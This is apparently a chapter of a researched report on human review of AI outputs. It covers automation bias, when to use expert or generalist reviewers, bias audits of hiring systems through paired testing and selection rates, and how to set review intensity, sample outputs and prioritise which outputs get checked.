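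Reviewers can have the knowledge to see that an AI output is wrong and still follow it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists received misleading AI estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases in which they had chosen the correct BI-RADS category, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI.

Most of this evidence comes from a few kinds of medical imaging. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, points out that nobody has run such an experiment even in ultrasound. Experts who check contracts or accounts probably have some automation bias too, but its size is unknown. The checks in the lower part of the table above still need an expert, because a radiologist who follows a bad suggestion half the time catches the other half, while someone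 without medical training would catch almost none.

### An expert in the wrong specialty

The 153 physicians in the dermatology experiment were qualified doctors working outside their specialty, with six years of practice on average. Their first choice of diagnosis was right in about one case in nine. The test was hard, and they saw only a photograph, without the patient history a doctor would normally have. Xu and colleagues did not test dermatologists for comparison. Still, a clinic that has "a physician" check AI-written advice about rashes should not assume that a medical degree is enough.

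Among the physicians and students, those with more expertise in skin disease were also less likely to get wrong every case that the AI got wrong. This association was about as strong as the one with being a physician rather than a student. Label Studio, whose maker sells software for grading AI outputs, likewise advises choosing graders by their exact field, such as cardiology, oncology, employment law or mergers, and considers this more important than grading experience. This is a vendor's advice, not a research finding, but it fits the reason for using an expert at all. A mergers lawyer reading an AI-drafted dismissal letter may know no more than a careful generalist about the notice period, and may be less willing to admit being unsure about it.

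An exact match between the reviewer's specialty and the subject matters less for applying a rubric, and HealthBench's physicians disagreed about as often whatever their specialty. Once a specialist has written the criterion "tells the parent to have a doctor see the baby urgently", any physician can check whether a response meets it, and so can most parents. An organisation can therefore pay a specialist once for a good rubric and reuse it many times.

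### What experts cost

Label Studio puts the price of expert grading at $50 to $200 an hour. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reducing the number of human grades needed to test an AI judge, puts the price of an expert oncologist at up to $500 an hour. At that rate, a five-minute check costs about $42.

Some checks take much longer. The 13 oncologists who worked on CancerGUIDE spent more than 130 hours working out the right treatment for 121 patients, or over an hour per patient. Checking somebody else's answer would take less time. Unell and Codella's team don't say what they paid, but at $500 an hour the work would come to at least $65,000, about $540 a patient. Few organisations could afford this for every output, and many places don't have enough oncologists to do it.

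AI developers have the same problem when they choose people to grade their models. OpenAI used physicians for HealthBench and people from each tested occupation for GDPval. These projects show that developers are willing to pay for specialists, but not how much grading work has moved away from generalists. Freitag and colleagues explained in 2021 why untrained raters become less useful as translation systems improve. These raters can tell bad translations from good ones, but when all the translations are good, inconsistencies in their ratings hide the differences. The same reasoning applies to medicine, law and software now that models make fewer of the mistakes that any careful reader can spot.

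### Dividing the work

One output often needs both kinds of reviewer. Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI, collected 141 healthcare tasks that people wanted AI to do. Of the tasks that required professional judgement, 89% also involved gathering information or drafting a document. A generalist can check much of the gathering and drafting, which leaves the expert more time to check the judgement. It therefore makes more sense to divide the checks between reviewers than to classify whole outputs as suitable for a generalist or an expert.

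When generalists and experts share the review, a generalist first compares the output with its sources, confirms that the citations exist, and checks that no required item is missing. Experts then examine the substance of every output, or only of those the generalist forwards. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) recommends a version of this for maintaining a medical test set, in which physicians spend their scarce time on the items that need it most.

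Generalists can find it difficult to decide what to pass on to an expert. A written trigger has to describe something a person without training can recognise. "Ask a doctor if you see a medical problem" does not work, because the generalist cannot see the problem. A clinic that uses AI to draft replies to patients might begin its list like this.

| Trigger | Why it works without medical knowledge |
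|---|---|
| The patient mentions a symptom on the clinic's urgent list | The reviewer matches words and does not interpret them |
| The reply names a medicine or a dose | The name is on the page |
| The reply tells the patient to start, stop, change or wait for something | The reviewer looks for an instruction |
| The patient is pregnant, under two years old or has had a transplant | The record contains this |
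| A claim appears in neither the record nor the clinic's own guidance | The reviewer has searched both |
| The reviewer is unsure for any other reason | Nobody has to justify asking |

The first trigger refers to the patient's message, not the draft, because a draft that overlooks a blood clot contains nothing suspicious. The generalist should also pass on the reason, such as "patient reports a swollen calf, draft does not mention it", so that a busy doctor knows what to look for.

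An example with invented figures shows what such a system can save and what it can miss. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 drafts, each of which takes five minutes to check. Having an expert check them all at $200 an hour would cost about $16,700. If a generalist at $25 an hour reads them all and passes 150 to the expert, the total is about $4,600. Suppose also that 40 of the drafts contain an error that only an expert would recognise, and that the triggers send 30 of those drafts to the expert. An expert who catches 70% of such errors would find 28 by reading everything, but only 21 by reading the 150. The clinic would therefore save about $12,000 but miss seven more errors.

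The difference may be smaller if the low-prevalence effect applies, because one in five drafts that reach the expert now contains an error, compared with one in 25 before. If the expert's detection rate rose to 90%, they would catch 27 errors.

The main weakness of this arrangement is that no expert sees the ten errors that match no trigger. The clinic can find some by having an expert audit drafts that the generalist passed, and then add a trigger for each kind of error found. Software can also help. For CancerGUIDE, Unell and Codella's team built a program that predicted whether an AI recommendation was correct, partly from how often the same model, or different ones, gave the same answer. Given one correct and one incorrect recommendation, a program this accurate would rate the correct one higher about 80% of the time. Disagreement between repeated answers is therefore a useful extra trigger,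 though it won't catch errors that the models make consistently.

Splitting review between generalists and experts saves little for some outputs. If almost every draft names a medicine, almost every draft goes to the expert, so the clinic might as well send them all. The split also saves little for cancer treatment plans, because the errors that would harm the patient are seldom in the part a generalist can check.

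### Choosing a reviewer

A professional title shows that somebody once had the necessary knowledge. To find out whether they can review a particular kind of output, an organisation needs to look at their current work and test them.

Recent practice matters most where the rules change. A lawyer who retired in 2023 would have learned *Chevron* as settled law. Recent practice may also help reviewers spot errors. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* recorded how experienced its participants were and how recently they had been classifying mammograms, because the researchers assumed that those with recent routine would find abnormalities more quickly and accurately. This is plausible, but the researchers did not set out to prove it.

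The most direct evidence of how well a candidate reviews outputs is a test with seeded errors. In the mammography experiment, the size of the differences between radiologists became clear only when the suggestions were wrong. The organisation can mix, say, 20 faulty outputs with 20 sound ones, then count the errors the candidate catches and the false alarms. The errors should include the kinds the expert is there to find, such as a missing contraindication, because a reviewer who is excellent at spotting wrong dates may be poor at spotting those. The faulty outputs should look as finished as the sound ones.

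A short test can rule out a weak reviewer but cannot rank two good ones. Someone who catches 16 of 20 errors has a measured detection rate of 80%, but their true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. People without the expected job title can also qualify through testing. If an experienced medical secretary reliably catches wrong doses in repeat prescriptions, the clinic has better evidence for assigning that check to her than to an untested physician, though she would need a separate test for any other check.

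Even a good reviewer needs the material the output came from. Label Studio gives the examples of a radiologist, who should have the original scan open beside the grading form, and a security analyst, who needs the raw network data rather than a summary. Without these, the expert can only judge whether the output is plausible, roughly as the lay readers of medical answers did.

Finally, the reviewer should not be the person who produced the draft. Someone who wrote the instructions for the AI, chose the best of five versions and polished the wording has already decided that the draft is good, and may have a deadline that depends on it. Knowing where the work came from can still bias an independent reviewer, in a direction that is hard to predict. The physicians who knew that GPT-3 had written an answer gave it a lower mark, whereas the Greek teachers changed a harsh mark less when they thought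 an AI had suggested it. When an organisation tests its reviewers, it can avoid both effects by including some human work and removing the labels.

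## Can a reviewer see bias in a single output?

A reviewer can see bias in a single output if it is in the wording. If an AI system drafts a rejection letter saying that "a mother of two might struggle with the travel", any careful reader will notice the stereotype. Readers can also spot a slur, and those who open the case file can spot a summary of a workplace dispute that gives only the manager's side. A written standard can forbid stereotypes, slurs and one-sided summaries.

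Now suppose the letter says that the company chose people with more experience. Nothing in the letter is objectionable, and the reason may be true. But if the system rejects 55% of women and 50% of equally qualified men, it treats women worse. This bias is a difference between two rates, so a reviewer can't see it in a single letter and has to compare outcomes across many.

Bias in people's everyday behaviour can be similarly hard to see in a single act. In an experiment described in Scientific American's *Discrimination Persists in Society—but Who Discriminates?*, 87% of students held a door for a white person and 82% for a Black person. Someone who saw one student let the door close on a Black person could not tell whether race was a factor, because 13% of students did the same to a white person.

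### Why reading case by case fails

In *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) had people screen a fictional company's decisions on pay rises. Participants first learned the company's rule that employees deserve a rise if their three performance scores average more than 3.5. They then looked at 256 decisions, each with the employee's name, portrait and scores, and flagged those that might be biased. The panel making the decisions favoured men in one study and made mistakes equally often for both genders in another.

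| Panel | Deserving women denied a rise | Deserving men denied a rise | All women given a rise | All men given a rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours men | 32 of 64 | 0 of 64 | 32 of 128 | 96 of 128 |
| Makes mistakes regardless of gender | 24 of 64 | 24 of 64 | 64 of 128 | 64 of 128 |

A decision to deny a deserving woman a pay rise looks the same under either panel. Participants who know the rule for who deserves a rise can see that the decision is wrong, but they need the men's results to judge whether gender explains it. Most reviewers of AI hiring recommendations know even less, because they have no formula for who deserved the job.

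Without a comparison, people judge by what they expect discrimination to look like. Participants were more likely to suspect bias when a decision hurt the employee, and when it fitted the stereotype of a woman being disadvantaged or a man being favoured. According to Jakob and colleagues, the stereotype affected how willing people were to flag a decision, whether or not it was wrong. Reviewers would therefore probably raise fewer flags about a system biased against a group that nobody thinks of as a victim.

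Reading more cases helps surprisingly little if nobody counts the results. In *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025), participants chose between pairs of job candidates with advice from a supposed AI assistant. The assistant recommended the same gender in all 14 pairs that had a man and a woman. The chance of random picks all favouring that gender is one in 16,384. Yet only 8 of 294 participants reported any systematic bias in answer to an optional question about whether they had noticed anything about the tool. Others may have noticed the bias and not reported it. But 51 participants did guess at the assistant's method, suggesting, for example, that it gave extra weight to education or preferred the candidate on the left.

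A smaller bias would be harder to notice, even for someone keeping a tally. With selection rates of 45% for women and 50% for men, a reviewer who saw 100 applications from each group would find that the women were selected at least as often as the men about a quarter of the time.

### What reviewers did with biased recommendations

Employers often rely on reviewers to prevent discrimination. In a survey cited in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review.

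*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), the study behind that article, tested this safeguard with 528 online participants. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, so participants who rejected that candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. These are the results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or construction manager.

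| Simulated AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants copied moderate bias almost exactly, though not necessarily through carelessness. When four candidates are equally good, accepting the AI's suggestion is a reasonable way to break the tie. Each participant also saw only one set of moderately biased recommendations and could not tell from it how often the system favoured either group. Someone would have to add up many such choices to see the harm.

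Severe bias was easier to see, and participants resisted it a little. Those who considered the recommendations unimportant shifted their choices by an average of only 4 percentage points when the AI recommended only White candidates for high-status jobs or only non-White candidates for low-status ones. When equally severe bias went against the stereotype, their choices shifted by 49 points. The analysis was exploratory, but its result fits the finding of Jakob and colleagues that people look for the kind of discrimination they expect.

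The researchers also tested whether taking an implicit association test would change people's choices. The test measures how quickly people pair racial groups with words or pictures for high and low status, and employers sometimes use it in training on unconscious bias. Half of the participants took it before choosing candidates, and the rest took it afterwards. Taking it first seemed to reduce stereotypical choices by about 13 percentage points. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was, and participants' scores did not predict their choices. An employer could reasonably try such training, but not rely on it to cancel out a biased system.

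Warning reviewers that a system discriminates may not be enough either. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between two applicants for a job or loan, twelve times each. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose did well at a sums task or repaid more money. Some had no AI advice, while others saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat.

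The researchers told the professionals which AI they had, and explained that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate. The screen showed a separate grade for each characteristic, such as two pluses for being male. In this case the bias was visible in a single output, and the professionals could have ignored the gender and nationality grades. Yet the generic AI's grades influenced them as much as the fair AI's did.

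The AI had only a weak influence on the professionals. When one applicant's overall grade was clearly better, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision making* (2024), an earlier account of the project, reports that they "largely ignored AI advice". But even this changed who succeeded. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair AI the gender difference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality, partly because German professionals tended to prefer German applicants and Italians preferred Italians.

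In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, people put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. Their reviewing instructions probably needed a specific rule, such as "disregard any points given for gender or nationality", because a general warning left each person to decide how to act on it.

### When human oversight helped

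A study of real recruiting had a more encouraging result. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 jobs handled by recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each job, an AI system suggested 100 candidates. Recruiters could use the list or skip it, and could also search the full database of over 180,000 CVs. The researchers compared how often women and men reached the contact list:

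gender ratio = (women contacted / women available) / (men contacted / men available)

A ratio of 1 means that women and men had the same chance of being contacted.

| Who chose the candidates | Gender ratio |
|---|---|
| AI alone (if recruiters had simply contacted its top suggestions) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters, choosing from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| Recruiters, searching without the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters, using the list and then searching further | 0.85 |

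The recruiters improved on the AI's list but did not reach parity. They also had more freedom than the people in the experiments, who had to choose from the few candidates on the screen. A Jobindex recruiter contacted about 23 people per job and could search well beyond the AI's suggestions. The candidates recruiters found in those searches had the best ratio, 0.88.

The recruiters may not have noticed any bias. Jobindex's search results hid names, photos and gender, so adding women deliberately would have been hard, although Kaya and Bogers think some recruiters may have aimed for diversity. It seems at least as likely that the recruiters judged relevance differently from the AI, which may have learned recruiters' habits from the years when they could still see names and photos. If so, the improvement came from a second, partly independent selection.

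The comparison between recruiters with and without the list is less reliable because recruiters chose which jobs to use it for, and they may have chosen jobs where suitable women were easier to find. But for the jobs where they used it, the AI's own top suggestions had a ratio of 0.71, so a difference in jobs can't explain the rise to 0.79.

### Paired testing

An organisation can test whether a group marker changes an AI system's output by submitting the same case twice and changing only the marker. Researchers tested human employers this way long before AI screening. Wilson and colleagues recount a 2004 study in which résumés with typically White names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. The marker can also be a disability. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) compared how a GPT-based system treated résumés that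 did and did not mention one.

An employer could take 500 real applications, make two copies of each, and give one copy a typical man's name and the other a typical woman's. Pronouns and any other signs of gender have to match the name. Suppose the system gives both copies the same result in 470 pairs, favours the man in 22 and the woman in 8. Only the 30 pairs with different results help show whether the system is biased. If gender made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 would happen less than 2% of the time.

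The gap here is 14 applications in 500, or 2.8 percentage points, which is too small for anyone to notice by reading. Paired testing can detect it because experience, education and everything else are identical within each pair.

Since AI outputs vary from run to run, the employer should also submit some applications twice with the same name. If those results also differ in 6% of cases, random variation may explain why 30 pairs differed, but not why the differences mostly favoured men. For written outputs, the employer can also compare the wording. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), for instance, deals with AI résumé summaries whose evaluative language depends on the candidate's name.

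The paired test can't detect bias that affects both copies of an application equally. If a system penalises career breaks, and more women than men have taken one, it rejects more women, but both copies of each application lose the same number of points. Names are also imperfect markers because they can suggest age or social class, so Wilson and colleagues added memberships of student and heritage associations to their résumés.

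### Group-rate audits

An audit of selection rates can detect the effect of career breaks because it uses real applicants' outcomes. The organisation records how many people in each group applied and how many the system selected, then compares the groups' selection rates.

The main difficulty is the number of cases. Suppose an employer wants to detect a selection rate of 45% in one group against 50% in another. It accepts a 5% risk of reporting a gap when none exists (the 5% level) and wants an 80% chance of finding the gap if it is real (80% power). The usual formula, in which 1.96 and 0.84 are the values for those two choices, is:

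cases per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.50 × 0.50) / (0.50 − 0.45)²

= 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,560

An employer with 200 applicants a year from each group would need almost eight years of records. For a gap of 40% against 50%, about 385 cases per group are enough, or roughly two years of records. Small employers can find large gaps this way, but to find smaller gaps they need paired tests or data pooled with other users of the same system.

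US regulators have a simpler rule of thumb, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the other group's as a warning sign, but it is a poor substitute for the calculation. Rates of 45% and 50% pass, because 45 is 90% of 50, even though at a large employer that gap could mean hundreds of people miss out on an interview. If one group has three of ten people selected and the other has five of ten, the ratio is 60% and fails, even though chance could easily produce that difference.

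An auditor also needs to know which group each person belongs to. Jobindex stopped asking new job seekers for their gender in 2021 so that recruiters could not take it into account. To measure fairness later, Kaya and Bogers had to infer gender from first names. This worked well for Danish CVs but would be much less reliable for ethnicity or disability. It is better to collect the information separately and show it to the auditor but not the reviewer.

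The way the auditor presents the results also affects whether people see bias. If 20 women and 40 men apply and the employer selects 10 of each, a list of successful applicants looks balanced, but a list of rejected ones, with 10 women and 30 men, looks biased against men. Hsee and Li (2022), in *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination*, found that people's verdicts shift because they expect equal numbers in whichever list they see and don't work out the other one. The auditor should therefore report the selection rate for each group, here 50% for women and 25% for men.

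Averages can also hide unfairness. In the experiment behind *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination*, participants saw the qualifications and salaries of men and women in ten departments. They easily noticed when the better-qualified gender earned less. They were less likely to notice unfairness when the better-qualified gender earned more but the pay gap was smaller than its qualifications justified.

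An employer should audit the final decisions as well as the AI's recommendations, because reviewers can reduce bias or add to it. If possible, it should also audit decisions people make without AI, because finding bias in an AI system doesn't prove that dropping the system would be fairer. *Computer says 'no'* (2023), an audit of ChatGPT's CV screening, cites a field study in which automated screening cut the gender gap in interview invitations by almost two thirds compared with recruiters' manual screening.

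### Fairness measures can conflict

Suppose an employer has 100 places to fill, and 100 people apply from each of two groups. The job's requirements are met by 60 applicants in group A and 40 in group B.

| Policy | Selected from A | Selected from B | Qualified people selected from A | Qualified people selected from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select everyone who qualifies | 60 | 40 | 100% | 100% |
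| Select equal numbers | 50 | 50 | 83% | 100% |

The first policy treats all qualified people alike, but group B's selection rate is only 67% of group A's. The second equalises the rates by turning away ten qualified people from A and accepting ten unqualified people from B. An employer that selects only qualified people cannot satisfy both measures while the groups' qualification rates differ. Drawing 50 people at random from each group would satisfy both on average, but about half of those selected would be unqualified. The employer may also question the requirements, since an unnecessary one can create the difference between the groups.

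The choice of comparison group affects the result just as much. Jobindex's overall ratios compare women with men across all available CVs, whatever their occupation, so they don't show differences between occupations. Recruiters contacted female electricians at 0.59 times the rate of male ones, but female medical secretaries at 2.43 times the rate of male ones.

Fairness can also conflict with accuracy. Gaudeul and colleagues could not get satisfactory results when they tried to correct their AI for gender and nationality at the same time, so they removed both pieces of information. The lending model's accuracy fell from 92% to 85%. An organisation has to choose its measure and comparison group before an audit, or it can pick whichever gives the best result.

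### Whose judgement counts?

Selection rates can't show whether a joke is offensive or a news summary is slanted. People have to judge that, and their backgrounds affect what they see. Earlier research cited by Jakob and colleagues found that women were more likely than men, and Black people more likely than White people, to attribute bad outcomes for their own group to discrimination. Hirsh and Lyons, in *Perceiving Discrimination on the Job*, likewise found that workers' perceptions of race discrimination varied with their own race or ethnicity.

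People who report more discrimination may be better at recognising it, or they may need less evidence to report it. In a pilot study for the pay-rise experiments, both men and women were more inclined to suspect bias when a harmful decision affected their own gender. The men were slightly better at telling wrong decisions from right ones, although the researchers had reasons to expect the opposite. All this evidence is about how people perceive decisions and treatment at work. Background may matter more for annotators who rate texts for offensiveness, because they have no rule like "an average above 3.5" to apply.

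A diverse panel can help because people notice different things, and those whom a text insults may understand it best. But a majority vote can still override them. Suppose two of ten annotators belong to the group that a joke targets. Both call it offensive and the other eight don't, so the joke passes. If six of the ten belonged to that group and each group reacted the same way, the joke would fail. The organisation should therefore look at each group's ratings separately before combining them.

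Supporters of a fixed legal or editorial standard see the same example as a reason not to let panels decide. They argue that the verdict on a text should not depend on who was available that week, and that writers and job applicants need to know the rules in advance. Reviewers can also agree more easily on a specific question, such as "Does the text give a group's supposed character as the reason for a decision?", than on "Is this offensive?" However, if similar people write the standard, they may leave out insults that none of them has received.

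For decisions about jobs and loans, the fixed standard should override a panel's judgment, because a panel cannot vote to permit unlawful discrimination. For texts, a panel is most useful while an organisation is writing or revising its standard. If annotators from one group keep objecting to something the standard allows, such as a word other readers consider harmless, the editor can decide whether to forbid it and record the reason. Reviewers of any background can then apply the rule.

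## How much review does a task need?

Review intensity is how many outputs an organisation reviews, how deeply, and with how many people. A list of possible newsletter names needs almost no review, while a suggested dose of a blood thinner needs a lot, even if the same AI system produced both.

How much review a task gets should depend on how likely an error is, how much harm it would do and whether anyone could undo that harm. A nurse can't take back an injection the way a company can correct a web page in a minute. Some errors also get noticed without review. If a meeting invitation names the wrong room, the first person to arrive finds out, whereas a wrong tax code on an invoice can go unnoticed for years. The time a check takes matters too. Running a program's tests may take seconds, while comparing a long contract with the documents it is based on may take a day.

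### When a check pays for itself

A simple rule combines these considerations. Checking an output is worthwhile if:

error probability × detection rate × loss from an error > cost of the check

Suppose 2% of outputs are wrong, the reviewer catches 60% of the errors, and each error that gets through costs $1,000. The check is worth 0.02 × 0.60 × $1,000 = $12 per output. At the hourly rates in the earlier clinic example, a five-minute check by a generalist costs about $2, so it is worth doing. The same check by an expert costs about $17, so the expert would have to catch more than 83% of the errors to justify the fee.

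The loss in the rule is the average over all errors that would get through without the check, including those that somebody later notices or reverses. If colleagues would spot half of them before they did any harm, the average falls to $500 and the check is worth $6.

The same calculation applies to a second reviewer. If the first reviewer catches 60% of the errors and the second catches 60% of the rest, the second is worth 0.02 × 0.40 × 0.60 × $1,000 = $4.80 per output. The real figure is probably lower, because the two will tend to miss the same errors.

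A new version of the AI system can change how much review a task needs. If the error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, the first check is worth only $1.20, which is less than even the generalist costs. The organisation could then audit a sample instead of checking every output.

The rule leaves out false alarms. If the reviewer wrongly flags 10% of the sound outputs and each false alarm wastes $15 of somebody's time, false alarms cost 0.98 × 0.10 × $15, or about $1.50 per output. The loss is greater if the reviewer "corrects" a sound output and makes it wrong.

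A more serious problem is that the person who pays for the check may not be the one who suffers from the error. Suppose an insurer uses AI to draft decisions on claims, and a wrongful refusal costs the insurer $50 in complaint handling but costs the customer $5,000. The insurer skips the check because it is worth only 60 cents based on the insurer's own loss, although it is worth $60 based on the customer's. A fair calculation includes everyone's losses. Where a company has no reason to count other people's losses, laws and professional rules may still require the review.

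This also happens between colleagues. *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, an article from the University of Melbourne, describes a survey in which 40% of US workers said they had received "workslop" from colleagues in the past month. Workslop is AI-generated content that looks good but has too little substance to be useful. Recipients estimated that each instance took them almost two hours to resolve. A sender who skips a ten-minute check can therefore leave a colleague with hours of work that the sender never sees.

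The three numbers on the left of the rule are hard to know. An audit gives a rough error rate and a test with seeded errors gives a rough detection rate, but the loss is often a guess. It helps to try a high and a low value for each, because if both lead to the same decision, a better estimate wouldn't change it. The rule is least useful for deaths and serious injuries, where many people would object to setting any price, and where multiplying a very small probability by a very large loss gives a number that nobody should trust.

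### Two schemes with levels of review

Working out this sum for every output would take too long, so it is more practical to sort tasks into a few levels. The State of Oregon's guidance for state agencies, *Human in the loop documentation* (June 2026), does this in two pages.

For a low-risk internal use, the reviewer scans the output and verifies the details that would cause harm if wrong, including names, dates, amounts, policy references and any recommendations. For repetitive work, such as using AI to read text from scanned documents, checking a sample may be enough. For higher-risk uses, the agency has to describe the risks and the required review in more detail. Before releasing an output, the reviewer should be comfortable taking responsibility for it if it is wrong.

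A companion document sets out which uses belong at which level. It has the same title as the NIST document it draws on, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*.

| Level | Conditions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk | Internal audience, less sensitive data and appropriate human review | Summaries, grammar correction, chatbots that help staff find documents |
| Higher-risk | Any one of several features, such as a public audience, confidential data, or an effect on people's rights or safety | Public chatbots, assessment of job applicants, load limits for bridges |
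| Not allowed | The most sensitive data, or decisions without appropriate human review | – |

One risky feature is enough to move a use up a level, which is sensible because a small audience doesn't make a wrong load limit safer. But the levels reflect only the possible harm, not how often the AI system is wrong or how many errors reviewers catch. The final question about responsibility is also a weak safeguard. Most of the physicians in the experiment with patient messages could have sincerely given this assurance despite the errors they had missed. The framework is also least specific about higher-risk uses, because the state was still working out the requirements for them when it published the framework.

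Translators have had levels for longer. ISO, the international standards organisation, published a standard in 2017 for post-editing, which means correcting a machine translation. In ISO 18587, ISO (2017) distinguishes two levels:

- Full post-editing should produce a text comparable to a human translation.
- Light post-editing should produce a text that is merely comprehensible.

The choice between light and full post-editing depends on what the client needs the text for. An engineer who wants to know whether a Japanese patent is relevant may need only a light edit, while a company that prints a user manual needs a full one. The standard's requirements apply only to full post-editing, and an annex describes light post-editing for information.

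Oregon's levels depend on the harm an error could cause, while ISO's depend on how good the finished text should be. A text that needs little polish can still do harm if it is wrong, such as a warning that a factory sends to its own night shift. ISO's definition of light post-editing mentions comprehensibility but not accuracy, and a translation that says "take one tablet before meals" is comprehensible even if the source says "after". A client who orders a light edit should therefore state which errors of meaning the editor still has to correct.

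ISO is now revising the standard. According to Crossley's *ISO 18587*, an article for a British translation industry association, the revision keeps both levels but puts more emphasis on risk assessment and the customer's requirements. DIN (2026), the German standards body, published a draft in September that also covers generative AI and has an annex of questions for deciding whether a text is suitable for AI translation. DIN invited public comments until 11 November.

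### Checking a sample

If a reviewer checks 300 randomly chosen outputs and finds no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 1%. If 1% of outputs were faulty, the chance of drawing 300 sound ones in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. For any random sample without errors, dividing three by the sample size gives the approximate upper limit on the error rate at the same confidence level.

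This assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. If the reviewer catches only 60% of them, the rate of errors they can catch is at most about 1%, but the rate of all errors could be as high as 1% / 0.60, or about 1.7%. The same correction applies when the reviewer finds errors in the sample.

| Errors found in 300 outputs | Highest plausible error rate if the reviewer catches everything | If the reviewer catches 60% |
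|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 4.3% |

The calculation works only if the sample is random. The 300 most recent outputs may all come from one easy project, and outputs that customers complained about are worse than average. The result also applies only to the system that produced the sample, so if the supplier changes the model, the organisation has to review a new sample.

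Sampling suits repetitive work in which each error does little harm. Suppose a company uses AI to copy the totals from 10,000 old invoices into a spreadsheet. The invoices are much alike, so a reviewer can learn a lot about the rest by checking a few hundred. The errors probably also repeat. If the reviewer finds that the system misreads the number 7 in one supplier's typeface, the company can fix the problem and rerun that supplier's invoices, which corrects errors on pages that nobody checked. A few wrong totals will remain, but the company can accept them because each does little harm.

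Random sampling works poorly for errors that are rare and grave. Suppose that 5 of 10,000 AI-written dosing instructions could kill a patient. A random sample of 300 has only about a 14% chance of including any of the five. If the hospital finds no errors in the sample, it can conclude that the error rate is probably below 1%, but that could still mean nearly 100 dangerous instructions. To show that fewer than one instruction in 10,000 is dangerous, it would need to check about 30,000 without finding an error, three times as many as it has. Even if the hospital does find a dangerous instruction, it protects only that patient until it acts on the finding. The hospital therefore needs to check every dose before use, and can reserve sampling for low-risk content such as instructions on parking and visiting hours.

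### Choosing what to review

An organisation that can't check every output can do better than choosing which to review at random if it has some sign of which are likely to be wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and the organisation reviews the 200 that look most doubtful. If the sign is fairly good, those 200 might include half of the errors.

| | Reviewed | Not reviewed |
|---|---|---|
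| Outputs | 200 | 800 |
| Wrong outputs | 25 | 25 |
| Error rate before review | 12.5% | 3.1% |

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, give the general formula for the figure of 3.1%:

error rate among unreviewed outputs = overall error rate × (1 − share of errors covered) / (1 − share of outputs reviewed)

= 5% × (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.2) = 3.1%

If reviewers check the most doubtful fifth of outputs, the error rate in the rest is still 3.1%, compared with 5% across all outputs. An output counts as "covered" once a reviewer has looked at it, even if the reviewer missed an error. If the reviewer catches 60% of the 25 errors in the reviewed group, 35 of the original 50 remain.

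A good filter identifies which outputs to review first, but under the cost rule, whether to stop at 200 depends on how much an error costs. If a check costs $2 and an error costs $30, checking a doubtful output is worth 12.5% × 60% × $30 = $2.25, and checking one of the others is worth 56 cents, so the organisation should review the 200 and release the rest. If an error costs $1,000, checking one of the "safe" outputs is worth almost $19, so the organisation should review every output.

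Gulati and Wunder tested two such filters on mathematics problems, using three small open models. One filter was the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether its own answer was correct. The other was a small program that read the model's internal activity and had been trained on answers already marked right or wrong. When only 5% of the answers could be reviewed, the program found more of the errors than the first filter in all six tests, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. But it became less accurate when the researchers trained it on one set of problems and used it on another, although they also changed some technical settings. They advise testing a filter again after any change to the model, the data or the way the model runs, since a wrong answer with a high score goes to the user without review.

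Their results also matter to anyone buying a filter, because suppliers often summarize a filter's performance across all amounts of review in a single number. For one model, the two filters were hard to tell apart by that measure, yet at 5% review one covered 9.3 percentage points more of the errors. A buyer who can review one output in twenty needs to know what share of errors the filter finds at that level. A second AI model can also act as a filter, though it makes errors of its own.

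The easiest way to judge how much review an output needs is to ask the AI system how confident it is, but relying on the answer is risky. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) compared the confidence that models stated with how often they were right. Answers with higher confidence were generally more accurate. But on a test with images, all eight models were overconfident, and the gap between average confidence and accuracy reached 59.6 percentage points. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in 800 of 1,000 outputs, but only 90% of those are correct. An organisation that reviews only the other 200 will release 80 errors.

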